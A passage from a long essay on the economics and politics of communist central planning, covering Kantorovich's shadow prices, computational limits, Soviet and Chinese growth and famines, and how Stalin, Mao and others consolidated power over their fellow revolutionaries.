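The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had meanwhile found a way to derive prices for inputs from the plan itself. In the late 1930s a plywood trust asked him how to divide its work among different types of machines. His *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (1939) set out a general approach to such problems, now called linear programming, which finds the plan that maximizes some total without exceeding the available resources.

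Suppose a factory has 100 kilograms of wool and 180 hours of labour. A coat takes one kilogram and three hours, and a blanket takes one kilogram and one hour. The planners decide that a coat is worth 5 points and a blanket 3. Three plans push the factory to its limits:

| Plan | Coats | Blankets | Points | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only blankets | 0 | 100 | 300 | 80 hours |
| Only coats | 60 | 0 | 300 | 40 kg of wool |
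| Both | 40 | 60 | 380 | nothing |

The factory does best by making both coats and blankets. With one more kilogram of wool, the best plan would be 39.5 coats and 61.5 blankets, worth 382 points. That is 2 points more than before, so the extra wool is worth 2 points. An extra hour of labour instead would raise the total to 381, so an hour is worth 1 point. These values are prices for wool and labour, even though nobody has traded either.

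These prices let people make decisions without seeing the whole plan. A coat costs 5 points (2 for wool and 3 for labour) and a blanket costs 3, which are exactly their values. If a foreman proposes a shawl that takes one kilogram of wool and two hours of labour, and the planners value it at 4.5 points, he can work out that it would cost 4 and is worth making. Kantorovich called these prices "resolving multipliers" and later "objectively determined valuations", and western economists call them shadow prices. They are a counterexample to Mises's claim that planners can't price a producer good unless private owners trade it, at least for a problem small enough to write down.

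Soviet officials were slow to take up the idea. According to *Mathematical Economics in the Soviet Union* (Katsenelinboigen), Kantorovich wrote a book applying it to the whole economy in 1942, but the book was not published for another seventeen years. In his Nobel lecture, *Mathematics in Economics* (1975), Kantorovich reported successes in planning particular industries and in deciding where to grow crops. He defended Soviet planning in general and was optimistic about the future of his methods, but admitted that nobody had yet found an effective way to apply them to the national plan. Data were often wrong or missing, because nobody had needed them before. Managers answered to actual prices and targets, which differed from the theoretical ones. The models were also much better at describing what factories could make than what consumers wanted.

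### Twelve million products

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, asked whether Kantorovich's method could have planned a whole economy even with perfect data. With *n* quantities to choose, *m* constraints and a permitted error of *h*, the best guarantee he knew of for the number of steps a computer needs is proportional to

(*m* + *n*)^(3/2) × *n*² × log(1/*h*)

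If the number of constraints increases with the number of quantities, the calculation time grows roughly as *n* to the power of 3.5. Doubling the size of the economy makes the calculation take about 11 times as long.

The economist Alec Nove counted 12 million different products in the Soviet Union in 1983, down to particular types of ball bearing. In 2012 a good program on a desktop machine could solve a problem of that size in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same product in different places as different goods. With only 1,000 locations, the plan must set 12 billion quantities, and the calculation takes about 30 billion times as long, or roughly 1,000 years. Accepting a rougher answer saves very little time, because computing time depends only logarithmically on the permitted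 error. Calculating just the prices and leaving the rest to managers is no easier, as far as anyone knows.

Faster computers help less than one might expect. According to Francis Spufford's *Red Plenty*, a partly fictional account of Soviet planning, a critic in the 1960s calculated that a rival scheme with 50 million variables would take 100 million years to run. The blog Slate Star Codex estimated that 25 doublings of computing power since then had cut this to about three years. But it would take another 35 doublings to offset the extra computation required by Shalizi's thousand locations.

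The formula covers even the worst case for a problem of a given size, and a real economy might be easier, since most products use only a few of the 12 million others. *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) had already reopened the debate by arguing that computing had advanced. Shalizi accepts that some special structure might speed up the calculation, but points out that an economy doesn't split into separate problems, because every industry competes for the same workers. If planners split it anyway and had each computer solve its part without regard to the others, each computer would be much like a firm, and the mismatches between them would resemble the disorder of a market.

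Other difficulties would remain however fast the computer was. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much half empty as full, and no general method can efficiently solve large problems with many fixed costs like this. Factory managers also lie to planners. In one story from *Red Plenty*, planners give a tyre factory a quota of 150,000 tyres and a machine that can make only 100,000. The managers wreck the machine, hoping for a newer model. They get another of the old model because the planners measure the machine maker's output in kilograms, and the new model is lighter. The reviewer was unsure how many of these stories were true, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it was.

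Shalizi's most important objection is that mathematics can't determine how many points each good should be worth. If a coat were worth 7 points instead of 5, the factory should still make 40 coats and 60 blankets, but labour would now be worth 2 points an hour and wool only 1 a kilogram. The foreman's shawl would use labour and wool worth 5 points, so it would no longer be worth making. At 10 points a coat, the factory should stop making blankets. Somebody has to choose such weights for millions of goods, and people disagree about them.

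Voters could not study the whole plan. They might vote on a summary, but officials would then have to fill in the details, which also depend on values. A dictator would have a similar problem, because one person can't have real preferences about 12 million products. People also can't be sure what they want before they get it, so planners need to hear from them afterwards too. Shalizi, who is on the left and thinks markets respond too much to the whims of the rich, knows of no substitute for finding out what sells.

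### Soviet growth

In practice, Soviet planners drew up tables of the supply and use of major products, negotiated with ministries until the totals roughly matched, and gave factories output targets. They used neither Lange's prices nor Kantorovich's for the economy as a whole. This system worked better than Mises's essay might suggest. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that Soviet output per head roughly quadrupled between 1928 and 1970.

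Robert Allen, an economic historian, argued in *Farm to Factory* (2003) that few poor countries did as well as the Soviet Union in that period, with Japan the main exception. He built a model of the Soviet economy and changed one policy at a time to see how each had affected growth. Most of the growth came from using a large share of steel and machinery to make more of both, and from output targets that led factories to hire peasants whom profit-seeking firms would have turned away. Collectivisation, which forced peasants to give up their own farms, added little. In the model, an economy that kept private farms and traded with them would have industrialised almost as fast.

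Anton Cheremukhin, Mikhail Golosov, Sergei Guriev and Aleh Tsyvinski judged Stalin's economic policies less favourably in "Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?" (2013). They fitted a model with two sectors, farming and everything else, to data for 1885–1913 and 1928–1940, then projected the tsarist trends forward as if the revolution had never happened. Compared with that projection, Stalin's policies left people worse off by the equivalent of 24 per cent of their consumption between 1928 and 1940, and better off by 16 per cent afterwards. Somebody born in 1928 was 1 per cent worse off over a lifetime. These figures exclude the harm done by political repression, and Stalin's economy compares much less favourably with Japan's than with the tsarist projection.

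The two works disagree mainly about how Russia's economy would have grown without the revolution. Allen thinks tsarist growth depended on railway building and high wheat prices and would soon have faded, whereas Cheremukhin and his colleagues assume it would have continued. Nobody can observe a Russia without a revolution, so the result of 1 per cent is much less certain than it looks. But neither work suggests that industrialisation required collectivisation, which caused most of the programme's deaths.

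Growth then slowed for three decades. Western estimates that Gur Ofer collected in 1987 show it falling from 5.7 per cent a year in the 1950s to 2 per cent in the early 1980s. In "The Soviet Economic Decline" (1995), William Easterly and Stanley Fischer found that Soviet growth between 1960 and 1989 was the worst in the world, after allowing for how much each country invested and how well it educated its people. Military spending explained only a modest part of this.

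Easterly and Fischer's explanation for the Soviet slowdown is that new machines added less and less to output. If ten people work ten lathes, an eleventh is of little use until somebody reorganises the workshop so that one person can run two. Japan and South Korea also relied heavily on investment, but they were better at replacing labour with capital. Easterly and Fischer found that the Soviet difficulty in doing this could account for the slowdown even if Soviet technology had kept improving at a steady rate.

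One would expect this pattern if planners are good at building more of what already exists and bad at deciding what should replace it. A government whose peasants had hardly any machines could copy a Ford factory. It had more trouble when the next improvement depended on closing that factory and no competitor could force it to. Allen instead blames particular mistakes, such as refitting old plants and investing heavily in Siberia. The two explanations are compatible, because firms in a market economy also make bad investments, but bankruptcy stops some of them.

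### Steel, tanks and schools

Central planning did best when the government wanted large amounts of a few products. Soviet steel output rose from about 4 million tonnes in 1928 to about 18 million in 1940. In 1941 officials moved about 1,500 factories east, out of reach of the German army. In 1942 the Soviet Union built more than twice as many tanks as Germany, with far less steel and before most of the American aid arrived.

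Shalizi's problem of deciding how much each good should count in a plan is much smaller in wartime, because nearly everyone agrees on what matters most and will put up with shortages of everything else. Britain and the United States also rationed materials and told factories what to make during the Second World War, then largely stopped after it ended and people wanted different things again.

Communist governments also expanded education and health care on an enormous scale. Soviet censuses show that literacy among people aged 9 to 49 rose from 57 per cent in 1926 to 87 per cent in 1939. Life expectancy in China rose from somewhere between 35 and 40 in 1949 to about 65 by 1980, one of the fastest sustained rises on record, despite a catastrophic famine. Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen calculated in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that India would have had nearly 4 million fewer deaths a year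 if its death rates had matched China's.

This counts seriously in favour of those governments, but only partly in favour of central planning. A state can pay for teachers, vaccines and village clinics without setting the output of every factory. Sri Lanka and the Indian state of Kerala did this and achieved high life expectancy despite low incomes. Men's life expectancy in the Soviet Union began to fall in the mid-1960s, while planning continued.

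### Grain quotas and famine

The Soviet Union and China paid for industry partly by taking grain from the countryside, which led to mass starvation in both countries. Estimates of deaths range from about 5.5 million to nearly 9 million for the Soviet famine of the early 1930s, and from 16.5 million to 45 million for the Chinese famine of 1959–61.

Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared studied the Chinese famine in "The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959–1961" (2015). Grain output fell by about 15 per cent in 1959, but the country still produced far more than people needed to survive. Death rates were higher in regions that grew more food per head, whereas in normal years they were lower there.

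They attribute this to how the government set its quotas. It fixed them in advance from the harvest it expected, and took a larger share from more productive places. Suppose two villages each need 100 tonnes of grain to live on, and the state plans to leave each of them 110 tonnes. If both harvests come in 15 per cent short, the more productive village loses more tonnes, and because its quota doesn't change, it is left with less to eat.

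| Village | Expected harvest | Quota | Actual harvest | Left to eat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertile | 200 | 90 | 170 | 80 |
| Poor | 120 | 10 | 102 | 92 |

Both villages go hungry, the fertile one more so, even though together they have grown 272 tonnes and need only 200. If the state had cut its total quota from 100 tonnes to 72, everyone could have had enough to eat.

China exported about 4 million tonnes of grain in 1959, during the famine of the Great Leap Forward. A government with good information would have cut those exports, but local officials had been reporting enormous harvests to please their superiors, and Mao had just purged his defence minister for criticising the policy. Hayek had warned that a central office would learn about local changes too late. In China the delay killed people because the state controlled their food, and they could neither refuse the grain quota nor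 buy grain elsewhere.

In "The Political-Economic Causes of the Soviet Great Famine, 1932–33" (2021), Andrei Markevich, Natalya Naumenko and Nancy Qian compared regions across the Soviet Union and found that Ukraine had grown enough in 1932 to feed itself. Death rates in the famine were higher where more of the population was ethnically Ukrainian, including outside the Ukrainian republic, and the state took more grain from those areas than their harvests would explain. From a rough calculation, they estimate that bias against Ukrainians accounts for at most 92 per cent of the famine deaths in Ukraine. Historians still disagree about what Stalin intended.

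In the Chinese study, planners failed to adjust their quotas to actual conditions. In the Soviet study, planners adjusted quotas in a way that disadvantaged one people. Better computers might have helped with the first problem, but the same rulers could have used them to make the second worse.

Markets don't prevent famine by themselves. As Shalizi notes, they respond only to people who have money. About a million people died in Ireland in the 1840s while merchants kept exporting food. But starving people in Ireland could at least emigrate, and more than a million did, whereas in January 1933 Stalin's government forbade peasants to leave Ukraine in search of bread.

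### The return to household farming

China later undid part of its system, which makes it possible to measure the harm that part had done. Until the late 1970s Chinese peasants worked in production teams and shared what they produced. If one family in a team of 30 grew an extra 100 kilograms of grain, it kept about 3. In late 1978 families in the village of Xiaogang secretly agreed to divide up the land, and other villages did much the same. Each household promised to deliver a quota and kept whatever else it grew. The Communist Party first tolerated this and then promoted it. About 1 per cent of teams had switched by the end of 1979, and 98 per cent by the end of 1983.

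Chinese provinces switched to household farming at different speeds, so Justin Yifu Lin could compare them. His paper "Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China" (1992) used data from 28 provinces between 1970 and 1987. Crop output grew by about 42 per cent between 1978 and 1984, and he attributed nearly half of that growth to household farming and about a third to greater use of fertiliser. The government had also raised the prices it paid for grain, which encouraged farmers to use more fertiliser and similar inputs.

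Some of the fertiliser came from factories that planners had ordered in the early 1970s, and state scientists had developed the hybrid rice that was spreading at the same time. So planning contributed to the boom that followed when the state reduced it. Still, John McMillan, John Whalley and Li Jing Zhu had reached a similar result by a different method in 1989. They attributed 78 per cent of the rise in farm productivity to better incentives and the rest to higher prices.

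The switch to household farming brought a one-time improvement, and growth in farming slowed sharply after 1984. The improvement didn't require private ownership, since the land remained collectively owned. Families mainly gained the right to decide how to work and to keep what they produced beyond the quota.

### Poverty, war and the choice of rulers

Initial poverty and wars for survival, which defenders of the planned economies often cite, explain a good deal about why people in the Soviet Union and China were poorer than Americans, and why a bad harvest could kill so many of them. Russia had been through a world war, a civil war and a famine by 1922, and the Second World War killed about 27 million Soviet citizens. China had suffered decades of invasion and civil war before 1949. But this history explains much less about why Soviet growth was slowest in the 1970s and 1980s, after a generation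 of peace, or why quotas stayed high while people starved. Starting poor can also help growth, because poor countries can grow quickly by copying richer ones, as Japan did.

Divided countries allow comparisons between people who share a language and much of their history. When Germany reunited in 1990, most estimates put output per worker in the East at a third to a half of the western level, although the two had been similar before the war. East Germany had paid heavy reparations to the Soviet Union and lost millions of people to the West, so planning doesn't explain the whole gap. North Korea kept pace with the South into the 1970s and then fell far behind. But South Korea's government also had five-year plans and told banks which exporters to lend to, so the Korean comparison is between two kinds of state direction, one of which left firms to compete for foreign customers.

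These comparisons also can't separate the effects of planning from those of dictatorship, since East Germany and North Korea had both. China after 1978 is more helpful, because it changed how people farmed while the same party stayed in power. Lin's result is therefore good evidence about central control itself, or at least about central control of farming. The Soviet slowdown is also evidence about central control, but it is weaker because there was no similar dictatorship with a market economy to compare it with.

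The famines are stronger evidence about the particular regimes than about central planning. The Soviet Union's last major famine was in 1946–47 and China's was in 1959–61, and both countries kept planning their economies for many years afterwards. Planning gave Stalin and Mao the power to take food from people who needed it, and made it harder for them to learn what was happening, or easier to ignore it. Their successors kept most of the same planning system but used it differently. After bad harvests in the 1970s, for example, Soviet leaders bought grain from the United States.

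## Who ended up in control of the communist states

The harm a planned economy does depends heavily on who controls it. People who seize power for a cause usually expect to keep it themselves or pass it to colleagues who share their aims. The communist revolutions are a good test of that expectation because many of their leaders had risked prison or death for their beliefs, and other revolutionaries had warned them what might go wrong.

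### Warnings from Bakunin, Trotsky and Luxemburg

In *Statism and Anarchy* (1873), the Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin attacked "revolutionary dictatorship" as rule by a privileged elite. Marxists said workers would govern the new state. Bakunin answered that these would be former workers, who would look down on ordinary workers as soon as they took office and represent only themselves. He also doubted the promise that the dictatorship would be short.

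In his *Conspectus of Bakunin's Statism and Anarchy* (1874–1875), Marx copied out passages from the book and argued with them line by line. He wrote that a worker who takes office is still a worker, just as a factory owner who joins the town council is still a capitalist. Bakunin, he argued, would lose his fear of domination if he knew anything about the position of a manager in a cooperative factory. Marx held that once classes had disappeared, sharing out administrative jobs would be a business matter that gave nobody power over anyone else.

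A cooperative's manager is a poor model for the ruler of a state, though, because members of a cooperative can sack their manager or leave to work for somebody else. Workers can do neither if the state owns every factory and its officials choose their own successors. Bakunin wasn't a reliable guide to the alternative either, since he hoped a secret organisation of revolutionaries would direct the uprising.

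Trotsky made a more specific prediction in 1904, when he opposed Lenin's plan for a centralised party of professional revolutionaries. In *Our Political Tasks*, he complained that such a party would think for the workers instead of teaching them to act for themselves. Inside the party, the same habit would lead the organisation to replace the members, then the Central Committee to replace the organisation, and finally a dictator to replace the Central Committee. He called this "substitutionism". According to the British Marxist Tony Cliff, Trotsky thought the only protection was a mass party controlled by its members, with open argument about different ways to build the new society.

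Trotsky joined Lenin's party in 1917 and became its second most famous leader. His pamphlet then fell into obscurity, according to the Marxists Internet Archive. He helped bring about much of what he had predicted.

Rosa Luxemburg, a Polish-born leader of the German revolutionary left, wrote *The Russian Revolution* in a German prison in September and October 1918. She strongly supported the Bolshevik revolution, according to Cliff's *Rosa Luxemburg*. She never finished the pamphlet, which a colleague published in 1922, three years after right-wing soldiers had murdered her. In it she argued that no party had a ready-made recipe for socialism, so the Bolsheviks would have to experiment, and they could find their mistakes only if people who disagreed with them were free to speak. She warned that without elections, a free press and open debate, the result would be "the dictatorship of a handful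 of politicians", in which a dozen or so leaders made the decisions and selected workers came to meetings to applaud them.

In *History and Class Consciousness*, the Hungarian Marxist Lukács (1923) answered Luxemburg's criticism of Bolshevik land policy by saying that she, like almost everyone in 1918, knew too little about events in Russia. This is a fair point about land, but her argument about criticism doesn't depend on news from Russia. It is close to Hayek's argument about planners, but concerns political knowledge rather than prices. In January 1988, East German dissidents took her sentence about freedom for those who think differently to the state's annual parade in her honour, and the police arrested many of them.

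The three critics disagreed about the cause of the danger. Bakunin thought any state would produce a ruling minority. Trotsky blamed a way of organising a party, and Luxemburg blamed the suppression of public life. If Bakunin was right, no revolutionary government could have avoided the outcome, but the other two thought different choices might have prevented it.

### From the Constituent Assembly to the ban on factions

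The Bolsheviks overthrew Russia's Provisional Government in October 1917, by the calendar then in use. In November they let elections go ahead for a Constituent Assembly, which was to write a constitution. According to the historian Lewis Siegelbaum in *Constituent Assembly*, the Socialist Revolutionaries, a party with mostly peasant support, won about half of the 42 million votes, and the Bolsheviks won 24 per cent. Lenin (1919) analysed returns from 54 of the 79 constituencies and found similar shares, with 25 per cent for his own party and 58 per cent for the Socialist Revolutionaries, including their Ukrainian and other national parties.

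The Assembly met on 5 January 1918. It elected a Socialist Revolutionary as president and passed a land law before soldiers and Red Guards told the delegates to go home. The next day Red Guards kept them out, and the Assembly never met in Petrograd again.

The Bolsheviks had a reasonable complaint about the election. The Socialist Revolutionaries had split over the October revolution, but both halves stood on the same lists, as a Bolshevik defence of the closure, published on the Workers' Liberty website, points out. Voters who backed the revolution could therefore help to elect its opponents. Lenin also argued that soviets, the elected councils of workers, soldiers and peasants, were a higher form of democracy than any such assembly. Kautsky remarked that it was a pity the Bolsheviks had reached this conclusion only after they found themselves in the minority, and Lenin quoted the jibe in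 an angry reply. Lenin had in fact praised the soviets in this way since early 1917, but he had also demanded the Assembly. Luxemburg thought that if the lists were out of date, the Bolsheviks should have called a new election.

Lenin said in 1919 that he had not waited for a majority because the working class must take power first and then use it to win over most of the people. His party had been strong where it mattered most, with nearly four times as many votes as the Socialist Revolutionaries in Petrograd and Moscow and nearly half the votes in the armed forces. Once in power, it could win over peasants by giving them the landowners' estates.

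Many people who seize power for the public good reason this way, expecting to earn the public's consent afterwards. But a government can learn whether it has earned consent only by holding an election it might lose, and the Bolsheviks never held another such national election. The historian Vladimir Brovkin found that Mensheviks and Socialist Revolutionaries won many elections to city soviets in the spring of 1918, and that the Bolsheviks often responded by disbanding the soviets.

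Civil war followed, and foreign governments sent troops and supplies to the Bolsheviks' enemies. The Bolsheviks had defeated the main White armies by the end of 1920. They harassed the other socialist parties, sometimes tolerated them for a while, and had effectively outlawed them all by the early 1920s.

In February 1921 sailors at Kronstadt, the naval base that guarded Petrograd, passed *The Petropavlovsk Resolution* (1921). They said the existing soviets no longer expressed the will of the workers and peasants, and demanded new elections by secret ballot. They also wanted free speech for workers, peasants, anarchists and left-wing socialists, and the release of socialist prisoners. The anarchist Alexander Berkman observed in *The Kronstadt Rebellion* that the Bolsheviks had taken power on these same slogans.

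The government feared that the sea ice would soon melt, which would make the fortress hard to retake and easy for foreign ships to supply. The Red Army, under Trotsky, stormed the fortress across the ice in March.

The Bolsheviks' Tenth Congress, which met during the rebellion, extended the restrictions to the party itself. Its resolution *On Party Unity* banned organised factions. A secret clause allowed the Central Committee, sitting with its candidate members and the party's disciplinary commission, to expel one of its own members by a two-thirds vote. According to the editors' notes to speeches by Lenin, the congress rejected an amendment that would have sent disputed questions to general meetings and the press, and a delegate named Kiselyov opposed the expulsion clause. Lenin, who had compared the clause to a machine gun, apologised for the phrase and assured Kiselyov that nobody intended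 to shoot anyone.

The Central Committee first tried to use the clause that August, against Alexander Shliapnikov, a metalworker who wanted trade unions to run industry. The motion to expel him failed by one vote, according to a later party resolution, *On Certain Members of the Former "Workers' Opposition"*. The leaders could still defy Lenin on such a matter. Stalin's firing squads shot both Kiselyov and Shliapnikov in 1937.

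### How Stalin outlasted the others

Stalin became the party's general secretary in April 1922. His colleagues thought of this as an administrative job, but his staff assigned thousands of officials to posts around the country. Lenin, already ill, dictated notes that winter saying that Stalin had gathered enormous power and might not use it carefully enough. In a postscript, which Khrushchev later read out, Lenin proposed replacing Stalin with somebody more loyal, polite and considerate.

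Lenin also wanted to enlarge the Central Committee so that it could supervise its leaders. It grew from 27 full members in 1922 to 63 at the end of 1925. Stalin had great influence over who filled the new seats, so the reform strengthened him instead of restraining him.

Lenin died in January 1924. That May, senior party members heard his notes and decided to keep Stalin. Zinoviev and Kamenev, two of Lenin's oldest associates, spoke up for Stalin because they feared Trotsky more. Within two years Stalin had turned against them, with the support of Nikolai Bukharin, the party's leading theorist. In a letter to the Politburo of 6 June 1926, Trotsky protested that the party machine now decided what members could discuss and how far they could go. He then joined forces with Zinoviev and Kamenev, but it was too late. In October 1927 the leadership used its powers of expulsion to remove Trotsky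 and Zinoviev from the Central Committee, as *Resolutions and Decisions of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union* (2022) shows. On the eve of the next party congress, the opposition won about 4,000 votes from party members, against 724,000 for the leadership. Bukharin lost his position two years later.

Just before the October revolution, the Central Committee had chosen seven men as a Politburo to give the uprising political leadership. Stalin outlived the other six:

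| Member | What happened to him |
|---|---|
| Lenin | Died in 1924 after a series of strokes |
| Zinoviev | Shot in 1936 after a show trial |
| Kamenev | Shot in 1936 after the same trial |
| Bubnov | Shot in 1938 |
| Sokolnikov | Murdered in prison in 1939 |
| Trotsky | Murdered by a Soviet agent in Mexico in 1940 |
| Stalin | Died in 1953, still in power |

This Politburo hardly ever met, and Zinoviev and Kamenev had voted against the uprising, so the table lists leading revolutionaries, not members of a working government. But larger groups fared badly too. In his secret speech on Stalin, Khrushchev (1956) told a party congress that the police had arrested and shot 98 (70 per cent) of the 139 members and candidate members of the Central Committee elected in 1934. He said they had also arrested 1,108 (56 per cent) of the 1,966 delegates to the 1934 congress.

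Khrushchev said that about 80 per cent of the delegates had joined the party before 1921, so most were not latecomers who had joined for the sake of a career. They had also defeated Stalin's critics before the arrests, so most of them had taken his side.

Khrushchev described how the killing became routine. After an assassin shot Sergei Kirov, the Leningrad party leader, on 1 December 1934, Stalin had an official sign a decree that evening. It ordered courts and police to speed up terrorism cases and carry out death sentences at once, without waiting for appeals for mercy. The Politburo approved it two days later. Interrogators tortured prisoners into confessing, and the confession was often the only evidence. One victim, Robert Eikhe, who had joined the party in 1905, told the court that he would die believing in its policy.

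Khrushchev had his own reasons for blaming Stalin, praising Lenin and keeping quiet about his own part in the purges. He also left out that Eikhe had helped run the terror in Siberia before becoming one of its victims. The party members he mourned were a small minority of the dead. The police executed more than 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938, according to *On the Cult of Personality and Its Consequences*, an article about the speech. The article also claims that most of them were long-standing party members, which is very doubtful because the largest operations targeted peasants, former prisoners and ethnic minorities.

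Khrushchev also told the delegates that Stalin had sincerely believed he was defending the working class. If Khrushchev was right, Stalin never consciously gave up the cause, even as he decided for himself which parts of it mattered. He kept state ownership and built up industry, but he abandoned the promises of equal pay and government by workers.

The terror subsided after Stalin died. His heirs had his police chief, Lavrenty Beria, shot in 1953, but after that they stopped killing defeated leaders. Khrushchev made one rival ambassador to Mongolia and sent another to manage a power station. When his colleagues removed him in 1964, they gave him a pension. Losing a power struggle had become much less dangerous for Soviet politicians, but voters still could not remove any of them.

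### China, Cambodia and Yugoslavia

Mao Zedong led the Chinese Communist Party before it took power in 1949 and ruled until he died in 1976, so he did not lose control as Lenin did. His colleagues were much less secure. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister who had commanded Chinese troops in Korea, wrote Mao a private letter in 1959 criticising the Great Leap Forward. Mao circulated the letter and dismissed Peng. Red Guards, the student militants of the Cultural Revolution, later beat him repeatedly, and he died under guard in 1974.

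Liu Shaoqi, the head of state and Mao's expected successor, had said in 1962 that the famine was mostly the result of human error. In 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, calling on students and workers to attack officials who were supposedly restoring capitalism. In October 1968 the Central Committee expelled Liu as a traitor. By then Mao had purged so many of its members that the leadership had to promote alternates to make a quorum. Liu died in custody a year later without proper medical care. Andrew Walder, a sociologist, estimates that the Cultural Revolution killed between 1.1 and 1.6 million people.

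Mao did not control what happened to his cause after his death. Deng Xiaoping, whom he had purged twice, became China's most powerful leader and brought back markets and private business. Deng also wanted to prevent another leader from gaining as much power as Mao, and the 1982 constitution limited presidents to two terms. But the party controlled the legislature, which removed the limit in 2018, and Xi Jinping began a third term in 2023.

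In Cambodia the process took less than four years. Pol Pot's Khmer Rouge captured Phnom Penh in April 1975, emptied the cities and abolished money. Between 1.5 and 2 million of the country's roughly 8 million people died. As the regime's policies failed, Pol Pot blamed traitors inside the party. His security service sent more than 12,000 people to S-21 prison, many of them Khmer Rouge members and their relatives, and hardly any survived. In 1978 he turned on the party's organisation in the east of the country. Its leader, So Phim, killed himself, and some of his officers fled to Vietnam. They returned with the Vietnamese army, which drove Pol Pot out of Phnom Penh in January 1979. Foreign intervention ended the killing, and Bostrom notes that it is one of the remedies a global singleton would lack.

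Yugoslavia is the mildest of these cases. Josip Broz Tito led the communist partisans to power during the Second World War and ruled until he died in 1980. His government killed tens of thousands of real and supposed enemies around the end of the war. After breaking with Stalin in 1948, it also imprisoned about 13,000 alleged Stalin supporters on a barren island. It later became less repressive, gave workers some say in running factories, and let people work abroad.

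Stalin expected to get rid of Tito easily. He told Khrushchev that he would shake his little finger and there would be no more Tito. But Tito had his own army and considerable popular support, and he was outside Stalin's police system, which made him far safer than any member of the Soviet Politburo.

Milovan Djilas, one of Tito's closest colleagues, called for more democracy in a series of newspaper articles in 1953, and the party removed him from its leadership in January 1954. In *The New Class* (1957), published in New York while he was in prison, he argued from experience that communist officials had become a ruling class, much as Bakunin had predicted. They did not legally own the factories, but they decided how to use them, who would work in them and who would get the proceeds. Officials therefore had most of the benefits of ownership, as well as better housing, shops and holidays.

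Djilas's theory explains why communist officials held on to their position better than it explains the purges. A ruling class that wanted security would be unlikely to choose a leader who had 70 per cent of its top committee shot. The history of these countries suggests that a movement can keep power, and its top leader often does too, while most of the people who won it lose it.

### How founders lose control

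Ruthless people may be better at winning power. Hayek argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that unscrupulous people are more likely to succeed in a government that plans everything, because such planning requires overriding people's wishes. Suppose 32 leaders compete in pairs until one is left. Each has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to have rivals arrested, and a willing leader beats an unwilling one 80 per cent of the time. After five rounds, the chance that the remaining leader is a willing one is about 62 per cent.

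This explanation doesn't require power to corrupt anybody, since the decent leaders may stay decent and lose. But Stalin's defeated rivals were not especially gentle. Trotsky had taken hostages in the civil war, as he later admitted, and Zinoviev had supported mass executions. Some of the selection must have happened earlier, when a much larger group of socialists divided over whether to seize power.

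Emergency measures also remove the people who could restrain a leader. The Bolsheviks closed the Assembly during a crisis, suppressed other parties during a war, and banned factions during a rebellion. Many who supported each measure thought it was temporary, but it could easily outlast the danger because it had silenced the people with the strongest reasons to reverse it. Karl Radek, a prominent Bolshevik who later died in one of Stalin's prison camps, said at the 1921 congress that the new rule might one day be used against him and his friends, but he voted for it anyway.

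Khrushchev defended Lenin by saying that Lenin used harsh methods only when the revolution was fighting for survival, whereas Stalin used them after it had won. Even if that were true, it would be a poor defence of creating the powers that Stalin used, because a party that builds a secret police force to survive a war still has it after the war.

Control of appointments can turn a modest office into the most important one. The historian Robert Daniels described a "circular flow of power" in the Soviet party. The general secretary's staff chose local party secretaries, who managed the selection of congress delegates. The delegates elected the Central Committee, which confirmed the general secretary. If he replaced a third of the local secretaries each year, chosen at random, 56 per cent of them would owe him their jobs after two years. He could then win votes without persuading anybody, and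 his rivals might not notice his advantage until they lost a vote.

Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist, thought something similar would happen even in a democratic party. In *Political Parties* (1911) he studied Germany's Social Democrats and concluded that every large organisation ends up under the control of a few people, which he called the iron law of oligarchy. A big party needs full-time leaders, who gain skills and contacts that ordinary members lack. They also control its newspapers and funds, and most members are too busy or too grateful to oppose them.

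This law has exceptions. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes an American printers' union whose members regularly voted out one internal party and elected the other. The Bolsheviks had banned this kind of organised rivalry within their own party in 1921. Michels's theory also predicts that leaders will become a comfortable clique, not that they will rule by terror. The German Social Democrats he studied later governed their country and left office when they lost their majority.

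Milan Svolik, a political scientist, tried to explain why a dictator's allies let him become strong enough to destroy them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), he found that coups by insiders removed about two-thirds of the 303 dictators who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008. Allies can therefore restrain a dictator by threatening to overthrow him. But a coup is dangerous, and they can't always tell whether he is gathering power or just doing his job.

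Suppose an ally values his present position at 60, a successful coup at 100 and a failed one, in which he would die, at 0. A coup with an even chance of success is worth 50 to him, so he does nothing. The dictator then puts a friend in charge of the police. This reduces the value of the ally's position to 50, but it also reduces a coup's chance of success to 40 per cent, so he still does nothing. After several more steps, his position may be worth 10 and a coup 5. He would have rebelled at the start if he had known where this would end, but at each step it seemed better to wait.

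This is a simplified version of Svolik's argument, and it fits Stalin's rise well. Zinoviev, Kamenev and Bukharin all helped him when they might have stopped him. Khrushchev recalled his colleague Nikolai Bulganin later saying that a man invited to see Stalin as a friend did not know whether he would go home afterwards or to jail. Svolik thinks that regular meetings and clear rules help allies notice a grab for power while they can still resist it. But Stalin held no party congress between 1939 and 1952.

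Svolik's model also explains why belonging to the winning group offers less protection than it seems to. Ten people who seize power together may each expect a tenth of the influence. But if one later defeats the rest, the other nine will have helped create a ruler nobody can restrain.

### Other revolutions and elected communists

The communist states might be unusual, so it helps to look at more countries. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. A country had a 57 per cent chance of being a democracy five years after a successful nonviolent campaign, compared with less than 6 per cent after a successful violent one.

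Part of this gap may arise because people are more likely to take up arms against the harshest governments, in places where democracy would struggle anyway. Chenoweth and Stephan allowed for how democratic each country had been beforehand, but nobody can measure every difference. Peaceful success doesn't guarantee lasting democracy, either. Mass protests and mutinies brought down the tsar in February 1917 with far less fighting than in the later civil war, but Russia's free politics lasted only months.

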